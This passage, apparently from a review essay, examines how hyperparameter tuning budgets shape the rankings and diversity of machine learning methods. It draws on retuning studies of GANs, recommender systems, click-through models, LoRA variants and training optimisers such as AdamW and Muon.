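Better tuning could also revive older methods. Bergstra and colleagues cite work on sorting small photographs into ten classes, in which networks with a single layer of feature extraction competed with the best multilayer ones, but only with the right settings for several hyperparameters. Researchers who had tried the simple approach with poor settings would reasonably have given it up. Gencoglu and colleagues argue more generally that an idea that failed because of a poor implementation may prove influential after a good one. How many such ideas retuning could revive is an empirical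 question.

Trials that need little compute also let researchers test ideas that no person would bother to try. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) agreed with the critics that components designed by people bias a search towards designs by people, so they removed the components. They searched short programs built from 65 mathematical operations of the kind that students learn by the end of high school, leaving out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. The search began with a population of empty programs. At each step, it deleted the oldest program, picked ten others at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy, such as adding an instruction. By using tiny tasks and skipping programs that duplicated earlier ones, they tested thousands of candidates per second on each processor core. They needed this speed because good programs can be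 as rare as one in a trillion in this space, even for a trivial task.

From this empty start, the search arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, and then found programs that did better than such a network on small image tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the search from an existing algorithm. When data were scarce, the search added something like *dropout*, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. But most of what Real and colleagues describe is rediscovery, which supports the idea that a search can escape its designers' assumptions more than the idea that it will find something new. People may also have already found the techniques that work best on tasks of this sort.

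Different tasks may call for different models, in which case more tuning for each task would produce more variety. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) optimised the transformer separately for individual data sets by changing the simple non-linear functions inside it. The standard version was often not the best, and the best changes varied from task to task, although language and computer code had more in common with each other than the algorithmic tasks did. Small changes improved training speed, performance on new data and consistency between runs. But all the resulting models were still transformers, so they would belong in the last row of the table above, where there are many kinds of model that lie close together.

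Finally, a program drops any design that scores badly, however established, while a researcher who has spent years on a method has reasons to try it again. An ordinary search returns one best design, but *quality-diversity* search, which Schneider (2025) applies to network design in *Advancing Hyperparameter Optimization*, returns several. A researcher divides the possible designs into groups, for example by the memory they need, and the search looks for the best design in each group. One run therefore returns good networks for different hardware. This answers the complaint about a single score, at least for the qualities the researcher chose to group by.

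The restrictions on search spaces may also loosen. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* recommends starting with large, varied spaces and having a program remove the parts that perform badly. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents can edit all the source code of an existing method, and contrasts this with the "closed-world assumption" of older searches. But an agent that starts from a leading method's code also starts with that method's design choices.

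### Who gets the extra trials

Both arguments involve trials that take less compute, and the effect of these trials depends on how researchers allocate them. Suppose a group can run 100 trials, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the group uses every trial on a familiar method with mean 90, it can expect a best score of 92.5. If it instead gives ten trials to each of ten unfamiliar designs and one of them has mean 92, it can expect at least 93.5 and will have found something new. If all ten have mean 88, it can expect 90.5, two points less than with the familiar method. Stirling makes the general point that diversity usually requires backing options that look weaker at the time. A group that needs a high score by the next conference deadline has good reason to stay with the familiar method, and will then use the extra trials only to tune it further.

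The division of trials between groups also matters. In the earlier example, the older method had 50 trials to the new method's five and won by 0.6 points. If trials become ten times cheaper for everybody, the budgets rise to 500 and 50, and the older method wins by only 0.3 points. Extra trials bring diminishing gains, so a general fall in price helps the side with the smaller budget. If the price falls only for large laboratories, the gap widens. Transferring settings from small models can also help either side, since it lets newcomers tune unusual designs and owners of standard designs tune theirs more thoroughly.

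Both views therefore predict that a neglected method will do better against its rivals when somebody gives it an equal tuning budget. They differ over how often researchers will do this unless a rule or a reviewer insists. If search narrows the range, the winners of separate searches on the same benchmark should resemble each other and existing designs. A growing share of papers should also deal with a few families of models, especially where tuning takes a lot of computation. If search widens the range, broad searches should turn up good designs that experts had not considered, and new or revived kinds of model should appear in print after tuning comes to need less computation. In either case the timing matters, because a literature can also narrow for other reasons, such as the kinds of chip available or one method being better.

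Both predictions about the literature could come true together. Suppose a field begins with two very different kinds of model, each the subject of half the papers. Ten years later, 90% of the papers deal with one kind and the other 10% are spread evenly over ten others, with all eleven kinds at a distance of 1 from one another. The field has widened in the number of kinds, which has risen from two to eleven, but D has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 because most of the work has narrowed to one kind.

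## What happened when older methods were tuned as hard as new ones

From 2017 onwards, several groups thoroughly tuned older methods in fields where new deep learning models were appearing every few months. Some tuned old and new methods under the same rules. Others tuned only the older methods and ran the new ones with the settings their inventors had published. The second design takes less computation, but it may favour the older methods, reversing the usual bias instead of removing it.

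### Image generators and language models

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants, which differ mainly in the *loss function*, the formula that training is meant to minimise. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them, along with a different kind of image generator, on four collections of small images, using nearly the same network throughout. For each model and collection, the researchers trained 100 random configurations, then retrained the best one 50 times with different random seeds. The whole study would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

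*Are GANs Created Equal? A Large-Scale Study* scored GAN variants by *Fréchet Inception Distance*, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. It concluded that most models could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that no variant consistently beat the *non-saturating* GAN from the paper that introduced GANs. A poor variant with a large tuning budget could also beat a good variant with a small one.

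Their figures are less even than this summary suggests. The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections. On handwritten digits the averages were 6.7 and 6.8, a difference well inside the variation between seeds, but on photographs of celebrities they were 41.3 and 55.0. The ranking depended heavily on the images. A refinement of the Wasserstein GAN did best of all on the celebrities, at 30.0, and worst of the seven GANs on the digits, at 20.3. The non-saturating GAN's hyperparameters also transferred better between collections. When Lucic and colleagues worked out good ranges on one collection and reused them on the others, the ranges for the non-saturating GAN carried over well, while the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change.

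Lipton and Steinhardt's example from language modelling comes from work by Gábor Melis and colleagues. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), they re-examined two published improvements on the LSTM, a standard network for processing text in sequence, and found that the standard LSTM did best under a fair tuning procedure. In metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues found in 2020 that years of reported advances were marginal at best.

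### Recommender systems

Researchers have done more retuning on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, than almost anywhere else. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) re-examined a benchmark of ten million film ratings, on which models predict ratings they have not seen. Over five years, leading conferences had published a series of new methods that clearly beat *matrix factorisation*. This older technique describes each user and each film by a list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

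Those papers reported an error of 0.8197 for one Bayesian version of matrix factorisation. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and got 0.7633, which matched the best error reported for a newer method after five years of research, 0.7634. They then added information about when people gave their ratings and which films they had rated, using techniques that were mostly about a decade old, and reached 0.7485. This further gain of 0.015 was almost as large as the 0.018 that the newer methods had achieved between 2013 and 2017.

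One warning sign in the published results was that two of the baselines, with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803, were essentially the same method under different names, so the gap of more than 0.02 between them came from how people ran it. Reporting a standard deviation, a usual safeguard, did not help. One paper gave a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but that figure measures the variation within one set-up and does not measure whether the set-up is poor.

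Rendle and colleagues also doubt that hyperparameter search would have solved the problem. They suspect that search spaces are often incomplete because they leave out steps that an experienced user takes without thinking, such as recentring the data, shuffling it or stopping training early. Tuning an unfamiliar method fairly with a program therefore still requires somebody who knows the method to write the search space. They contrast the benchmark with the Netflix Prize, a competition that rewarded a low error however a team achieved it. Competitors kept rerunning plain matrix factorisation, and its error on the same test data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. For comparison, the leading teams needed a year to improve by 0.01. Academic reviewers, by contrast, seldom consider a better result from an old method worth publishing.

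Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, studied *top-n* recommendation, in which a program ranks items instead of predicting ratings. They looked for every long paper on deep learning for this task published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and found 18. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could obtain working code and at least one of its data sets, and only seven qualified. For comparison with those seven, they tuned a handful of simple methods, each with 35 trials of Bayesian optimisation. Most were *nearest-neighbour* methods, which recommend items that similar users liked, or items similar to those the user already liked.

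The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. On one data set, a program that recommended the most popular items to everybody included the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. Poor tuning of the older methods was not the only reason the neural ones had looked better. One neural method had a huge lead on the training and test split that its inventors had shared. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the inventors' paper described, the method did no better than recommending popular items.

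The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was at most 5%, and on the Netflix data that lead disappeared when both methods were tuned for the measure used to evaluate them.

The longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), covered 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Every baseline now got 50 tuning trials, and the study fitted 41,000 models in total. Nearest-neighbour and other simple methods beat eight of the 12 neural methods. Once the baselines also included linear models and matrix factorisation, only one neural method was clearly better, and on only one of its data sets.

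Weak baselines had also spread from paper to paper. A 2017 method that replaced the multiplication in matrix factorisation with a neural network became the standard baseline for most later neural methods, although tuned older methods beat it on both of its data sets. A later method could therefore appear to be an advance by beating it, even if it was worse than the tuned older methods.

In all but one case, these studies ran the neural methods with their published settings. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022) removed this imbalance in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* by tuning all ten algorithms under identical conditions on three data sets. Neither of the two neural models came first on any accuracy measure.

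### Reported, rerun and retuned

A retuned score can differ from a published one because of the tuning or because of the data. *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separated these two effects. Click-through rate models predict whether somebody will click on an advertisement. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, and companies with many users consider a gain of 0.1 percentage points worth having. Zhu and colleagues ran more than 7,000 experiments on 24 models. For four recent neural networks they published three scores: the one in the original paper, the one from running that paper's settings on their own preparation of the data, and the one from a new hyperparameter search. The AUC scores on the first of their two data sets, in per cent, were as follows.

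| Model | Reported | Rerun | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt+ | 80.83 | 80.92 | 81.34 |
| FiGNN | 80.62 | 80.89 | 81.41 |
| FiBiNET | 81.03 | 80.88 | 81.34 |
| AFN+ | 80.74 | 80.84 | 81.34 |

For AutoInt+, the change of data added 0.09 points and the new hyperparameter search added 0.42. On the second data set, the change of data added more than the search did. The model's score rose from 77.74 to 79.13 when Zhu and colleagues reran it on their data, and then to 79.53 after tuning.

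The published scores of the four models differ by up to 0.41 points, but most of that gap disappears in the rerun column, before any tuning. Tuning then raises all four scores by about half a point. Anyone who tuned a fifth model of the same quality but left the other four at their old settings would therefore report a lead of about half a point, five times the gain that companies consider worthwhile. FiGNN has the lowest published score but the highest score after retuning.

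Differences between models sometimes remain after retuning. On the second data set, FiBiNET finished 0.38 points ahead of the next best of these four models. Logistic regression, the oldest method in the benchmark, stayed about two points behind the best networks on both data sets. The number of tuning runs also varied widely, averaging 73 per model but ranging from fewer than ten to 544.

### The same pattern in 2025 and 2026

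Many researchers knew of these results by 2021, but the problem has persisted. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined models designed to infer what a user wants from a visit. They could run the code for five of 13 papers, almost the same proportion as in 2019. Each of the five models performed worse than at least one traditional method tuned with 35 to 50 trials.

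Some of these papers also used shared settings, the practice that distorted rankings among Chen and colleagues' image networks. The inventors of two of the models fixed the *embedding size*, the length of the list of numbers that describes each user or item, at 64 for some or all of the rivals, which one paper said was "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues consider this a mistake because the best embedding size differs between methods.

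*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) studied four recommenders published at a leading conference in 2023 or 2024. All four were based on *diffusion*, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to remove noise step by step. For each one, at least one existing method did as well or better.

The pattern extends to large language models. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a new task, and LoRA is the standard way to do this with modest computing resources. It leaves the model's weights W unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + BA (with a scaling factor on BA). Inventors of newer variants have reported large gains, including one of 37.2% over plain LoRA on commonsense reasoning and another of 40% on top of that. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on such variants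 used a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned all three of the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) and the size of the small matrices.

One study tuned the hyperparameters of plain LoRA and nine variants on four models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion weights. After tuning, all ten methods performed within 1 to 2% of each other. In one experiment on mathematics problems, the best method led the second best by 0.02% and the worst by 0.84%.

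The methods needed different learning rates to reach these results, and optimisation theory explains why. The best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures how sharply the error surface curves in its most curved direction. On a sharply curved surface, a large step overshoots the minimum. Some variants begin training at a point where λ is much larger than it is for plain LoRA, so they need smaller steps. For one of them, the best rate differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten. In the more than 3,000 experiments in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA with proper settings also matched or beat most of its variants.

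### What a tie proves

If an older method ties with a newer one after retuning, the evidence for an improvement was weak, but the newer method may still have value. Rendle and colleagues point out that the newer film-rating methods might also improve with more careful tuning, and say that the research produced useful techniques whatever its scores. One model that Shehzad and colleagues studied did improve with better settings. With its inventors' code and settings, its recall on one data set (the share of relevant items that it found) was 0.133, far below the published 0.179. With settings from another group's systematic search, its recall rose to 0.173. The best simple method scored 0.183, a much smaller lead than the first attempt suggested.

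The baselines also get several chances, because a new model counts as beaten if any one of them does better. Shehzad and colleagues used five baselines, not counting the one that recommends popular items. If these five and the new model were equally good and luck decided their order, the new model would come first only one time in six, and five new models in a row would all lose to some baseline about 40% of the time. The count therefore doesn't show that the new models are worse than the old ones, but it does contradict the claims that they are clearly better. Luck is also a poor explanation where the same simple method wins on every data set and measure, as it did against the model with the recall of 0.173.

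Small benchmarks could hide advantages that appear at scale. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and more detailed images might bring out bigger differences between GANs. Anelli and colleagues gave a similar warning about recommenders, because their largest data set had fewer than 600,000 interactions after cleaning, against 100 million ratings in the Netflix Prize. Some larger tests have since favoured the older methods. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) tuned a matrix factorisation method from 2009 and compared it with newer ones on a set of songs with more than 30 million interactions. The older method beat Mult-VAE, the neural method that had done best in 2019, by 10%. The paper also found that some free versions of the old method performed up to 50% worse because they departed from the original, a fault that tuning would not necessarily repair.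 The LoRA experiments used models with up to 13 billion weights, still far smaller than the largest language models.

The choice of fields is harder to defend than the choice of papers. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically to avoid picking out weak papers, but they chose recommender systems because they already suspected trouble there. Their finding that simpler methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods they reproduced is therefore weak evidence about deep learning in general.

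Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, cast a wider net. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles on deep learning in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, and chose them without looking at any baseline results. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then wrote a baseline for each task, with 30 minutes of computing, no graphics processor and no pretrained weights. They measured its strength as

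(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from something like always guessing the most common answer. If guessing gets 50%, the published model 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is 38/40, or 0.95.

The median strength was 0.955, and the baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. The deep learning model kept its lead on the other 24, usually by a small margin, which is a much better record than in recommender systems. On six tasks the baseline recovered less than half of the gap. All six used raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms instead of tables of measurements, although the baselines did well on several other such tasks.

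This sample is biased because it includes only studies with public data, whose authors may be more careful than most. "Simple" is also a loose term, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural network library. But each baseline was a single quick attempt, so more tuning might well have closed more of the gap. In a test on nine tasks, raising the time limit to five hours increased the average strength from 0.88 to 0.96. That difference was not statistically significant, and the agents in the longer runs could usually see the published score.

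### Older kinds of model back in contention

Several older kinds of model became competitive again when they were tuned as hard as newer ones. Nearest-neighbour methods, linear models and matrix factorisation all matched or beat neural recommenders. Ellington and colleagues cite a benchmark of 45 tabular datasets on which decision trees still outperformed neural networks after an extensive search for both. These models work very differently from neural networks, so on Stirling's measure they would add more diversity to a literature than another neural variant would. This supports the view that search widens the range of published models, at least where datasets are modest in size. Older methods did not catch up on every task, however, and logistic regression trailed by two points in predicting clicks.

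Retuning could have the opposite effect among closely related models. If ten versions of LoRA perform equally well after retuning, most users have good reason to choose the simplest and drop the rest.

A good score on a retuned benchmark does not bring researchers back to a method either. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noted in 2021 that two simple, accurate methods based on random walks between users and items were almost unknown in the field, although both had been published at leading conferences. In 2025, Benigni and colleagues found that researchers working on recommendations within a single visit still rarely compared new models with well-tuned nearest-neighbour methods. The main conference on recommender systems has had a reproducibility track since 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the track's first 51 papers and found that it had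 made research more transparent but had done little to diversify its methods. Even the papers that check other people's results rely on the same few data sets, algorithms and measures of success.

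## Training algorithms, where the ranking depends on the tuning budget

Every neural network needs a training algorithm, and people who invent new ones face the same temptation as the inventors of recommender systems, which is to tune their own method and leave the old one alone. A training algorithm, or *optimiser*, is the rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of examples. It uses the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) moves every weight against its gradient, by a distance proportional to the learning rate. *Momentum* uses a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Adam, which dates from 2014, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. If one weight has steady gradients of 10 and another has steady gradients of 0.001,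 SGD moves one of them 10,000 times as far as the other, while Adam moves both by the same amount. AdamW is Adam with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It replaces a weight w with

w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w,

where m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

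AdamW became the default because it trains transformers much better than SGD does and gives decent results with little tuning. Large laboratories then published training recipes that used it, and other groups copied the settings. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) write in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that Adam and AdamW have dominated deep learning for nearly a decade.

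### An algorithm that contains another

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that some comparisons can be settled by theory. Momentum with its averaging switched off is SGD, so a researcher who tunes momentum fully can never do worse than one who tunes SGD. The same holds for Adam and momentum. Adam divides each weight's step by √v + ε, and when ε is very large this divisor is practically the same for every weight. Raising the learning rate by the same factor cancels the division and leaves momentum. A search over Adam's settings therefore includes momentum, but only if the researcher tunes ε.

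Most researchers left Adam's ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸ because it looked like a technical safeguard. Choi and colleagues therefore define an algorithm as an update rule together with the list of hyperparameters that the researcher may change. By this definition, Adam with ε fixed and Adam with ε tuned are two different algorithms, and only the tuned one must perform at least as well as momentum.

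They tested the argument on image and language tasks, with a separate search space for each algorithm and 10, 50 or 100 trials per search, depending on the task. Within the error bars, a more general algorithm never did worse than its special cases. The choice of algorithm made no difference on some tasks, but on a transformer language model Adam needed 60% as many training steps as momentum to reach a target error, and a quarter as many as SGD to match SGD's final result. The best values of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and for one image network the best value was 9,475.

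In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam gave worse accuracy on new data than SGD. Choi and colleagues reran one of those comparisons with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had done, they reproduced the original ranking. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four algorithms reached nearly the same test error. They concluded that the search space may be the single most important factor behind published rankings.

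Choi and colleagues' theoretical guarantee holds only as tuning effort grows without limit. A more general algorithm has more hyperparameters to search, so a researcher with five trials might do better with momentum. Choi and colleagues also chose each search space after preliminary runs, guided by experience that they say they cannot easily quantify. Rendle and colleagues similarly found with film ratings that a fair automatic search depends on someone who knows which values to search.

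### A hundred algorithms and no clear winner

The argument about special cases helps to rank two algorithms only when one is a special case of the other, and most pairs are not related in this way. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred training algorithms for deep learning and tested 15 of the most popular on eight tasks. They gave each algorithm four tuning budgets, which were its default settings or 25, 50 or 75 random trials. They combined each budget with four *schedules*, which are rules for changing the learning rate during training, and retrained each best configuration with ten random seeds. The study took 53,760 runs.

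Schmidt and colleagues found that no algorithm did best across all the tasks. Adam remained competitive, and newer methods did not consistently improve on it. Trying several algorithms with their default settings worked about as well as spending the same computation on tuning one of them. Retuning a single algorithm or changing its random seed often changed the results at least as much as switching to another algorithm, and they warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise".

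They left ε out of Adam's search space, so in the terms of Choi and colleagues they tested a restricted Adam. Nesterov momentum often beat it on images, and a search that included ε might have narrowed that gap. The tasks were also small, and none used a transformer, the architecture for which Choi and colleagues saw the largest differences. The study therefore could not show whether the choice of algorithm matters for language models.

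### Twofold speed-ups over a weak baseline

By 2025, a string of papers had reported that new algorithms trained language models faster than AdamW, usually by a factor of two. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these algorithms against AdamW and found that many of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. An algorithm that trains twice as fast as the untuned recipe may therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW.

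Their own tuning had three phases. In the first, they tuned each algorithm in six settings, which combined models of 130 to 520 million weights with different amounts of training text. They started near the configuration that the algorithm's inventors had published, tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this for all the hyperparameters (eight for AdamW) until no change helped.

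In the second phase, they looked for the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with the size of the model or the amount of data. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of the *warm-up*, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. They retuned only these hyperparameters in six more settings. In the third phase, they fitted a formula to the 12 sets of results and used it to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

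To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text. If a new algorithm reaches a given loss after 10 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speed-up is 1.3.

No algorithm achieved a speed-up above 1.4. A speed-up of 2 would halve the text needed to reach a given loss, while 1.4 saves 29% and 1.1 saves 9%. The best algorithms reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the lower loss also no longer led to better scores on ten standard tests of language understanding and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2 and the new algorithm Muon 67.0. The most accurate of the earlier claims was a speed-up of 1.4 for an algorithm called SOAP, whose inventors had run a separate hyperparameter search for their baseline.

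The algorithms that kept a clear lead on the smaller models, including SOAP and Muon, work differently from AdamW. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and AdamW treats each entry separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Suppose that the averaged gradient for four weights is

| | |
|---|---|
| 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 4.95 | 5.05 |

This matrix combines a strong pattern, in which all four weights change together, with one a hundred times weaker, in which the weights on one diagonal change in the opposite direction to those on the other. AdamW's first step changes all four weights by almost the same amount, so the weak pattern disappears. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, which here means changing only the top-left and bottom-right weights. In general, if the averaged gradient M factors as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the patterns, Muon approximates UVᵀ, in which every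 strength is one. It uses a few matrix multiplications because computing the factors exactly at every step would take too long.

Wen and colleagues also show that an unequal search could easily have hidden this lead. At twice its best learning rate, SOAP lost its advantage over MARS, an algorithm that treats each weight separately. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an algorithm discovered by a search program, so a shared value would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Loss curves also crossed late in training, when the learning rate falls, so comparing the algorithms earlier could have reversed their final ranking.

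### Two large benchmarks that disagree

Semenov and colleagues ran a similarly ambitious study and ranked the algorithms differently. They compared 11 algorithms by training 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million weights. At that size, AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, finished first, with MARS close behind. Muon did well in all their tests, but only in a version that applied weight decay to every weight. Without that change, it did worse than AdamW on their smaller models.

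Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from batch size. On small models, Semenov and colleagues used batches of up to about 260,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce noise by averaging. This explanation fits MARS poorly, because Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. They also used batches of a million tokens for their largest models, where AdEMAMix and MARS had their biggest leads.

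Different learning rates offer a better explanation. Semenov and colleagues tuned each algorithm on short runs, kept the settings for longer ones, and used results from small models to guide the search on large ones. This reduced the compute needed for a very broad study, but their learning rates on the largest models were between 0.001 and 0.002, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008 on models of 520 million weights. When Semenov and colleagues separately tested five learning rates on a small model, SOAP and Muon both did best at the highest, 0.002, so an even higher rate might have worked better. Choi and colleagues had checked for this problem and widened any search space that was too narrow. Nobody has yet run both protocols on the same models, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

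An experiment by Semenov and colleagues shows that the rest of the training recipe can also change a ranking. SOAP's inventors had used the settings of a popular code library, in which the learning rate falls only to a tenth of its peak and weight decay is weak. With those settings, SOAP did better than AdamW on a model with 583 million weights. When Semenov and colleagues strengthened the weight decay, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW did better.

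### A benchmark that charges for tuning

All these studies tested existing algorithms, so anyone who disliked a result could blame the tuning. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, proposed that inventors submit their algorithms to a common competition instead. They worried that the paper introducing an algorithm is usually also the main evidence for it, which gives its authors a conflict of interest when they choose the baselines. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, measures how long an algorithm takes on fixed hardware to reach a target score on each of several tasks, such as recognising speech, translating text and reconstructing medical scans.

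AlgoPerf has two sets of rules for tuning. Under *external tuning*, an algorithm's inventors submit one search space for all tasks. For each task, the organisers draw five configurations from it and keep the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median. Under *self-tuning*, the algorithm gets no outside search, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts as training time. Under either set of rules, inventors can no longer hide a large tuning budget.

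The scoring rewards reliability. For each algorithm, let ρ(τ) be the share of tasks on which it reaches the target within τ times the time of the fastest competitor. The score is the average height of this curve,

score = (1 / (T − 1)) ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 to T,

where T is a cut-off. Take a cut-off of 4. An algorithm that is the fastest on half the tasks and misses the target on the rest scores 0.5. An algorithm that reaches every target but always takes twice as long as the fastest scores (4 − 2) / (4 − 1), or 0.67.

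*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Under external tuning, the winner was Distributed Shampoo, which treats weights as matrices, as Muon does. It trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov's momentum). It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks but won by doing well on most of them. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so researchers must choose the length of training in advance. Schedule-Free AdamW removes this decision by using a running average of the weights as the finished model. Under the external rules, the same entry would have come eighth, so even a five-trial search gave an advantage.

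*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's 2026 results, which cover only self-tuning. Each of the 13 entries had to use one configuration for nine tasks, with only the batch size free to vary. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first, though it reached the target on only six tasks. The runner-up was called AdEMAMix but was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Its inventors had set its new component, a second running average, to phase in over 500,000 steps, but no task lasted more than about 113,000, so the component was hardly used. A version that did use it came twelfth. That version was fast on the language model, which agrees with what Semenov and colleagues found, but did not do well on the other tasks.

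The better version of Muon came sixth. Changing the hyperparameters of the worse version raised its score by 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the code, while a faster way of dividing the work among processors added only 0.02 to 0.04. Muon moved up to first place when the organisers made every target 12% easier, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets.

Kasimbeg and colleagues then measured how much performance each algorithm loses by using a single configuration. They ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks, and scored each run by dividing the time budget by the time to reach the target, so higher is better. For unfinished runs, they estimated that time from the progress so far. DiLoCo, in the table, runs AdamW for a number of steps and then applies momentum to the combined change.

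| Algorithm | Hyperparameters searched | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon is the best choice, by a wide margin, for a user who can tune for each task. NAdamW is slightly better for a user who needs one good configuration for all tasks. DiLoCo is the best choice for a user who can run at most five random trials. Its best results are poor, but only 1% of its configurations failed badly, compared with 70% or more for the other three.

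### Muon and AdamW by data, time and tuning

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on four small tasks. Two were language models with 18 and 34 million weights. The other two were image classifiers with 2.7 million weights, one trained on balanced classes and the other on severely imbalanced ones. Each algorithm got 23 candidate configurations per task. The researchers then trained each algorithm's best configuration with five random seeds, using matching starting weights, and looked at the test data only after fixing every choice.

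With equal amounts of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. Its validation loss, averaged over training, was 3 to 4% lower on language and 17 to 22% lower on images. With equal training time, Muon stayed about 20% ahead on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language. Muon's update, including its matrix multiplications, took 56 to 70% of the training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW's, so Muon processed less than half as much data in the same time.

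To study the tuning budget, Akhtar and colleagues drew configurations at random from the 23 and measured the *regret*, or how much worse the best one drawn was than the best of all 23.

| Random configurations tried | Expected regret, AdamW | Expected regret, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

These figures compare each algorithm with its own best result, not with the other algorithm. A rough calculation can put the two on one scale. If AdamW's best loss on language is set to 100, Muon's best is about 96. With one random configuration, the expected loss is about 107.5 for AdamW and about 109 for Muon, so AdamW is slightly ahead. With five, it is 100.4 for AdamW and about 98 for Muon, so Muon is ahead. The calculation is rough because the regret figures are averages over all four tasks and come from shorter runs. On images, Muon's lead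 is large enough that it stays ahead even with one random configuration.

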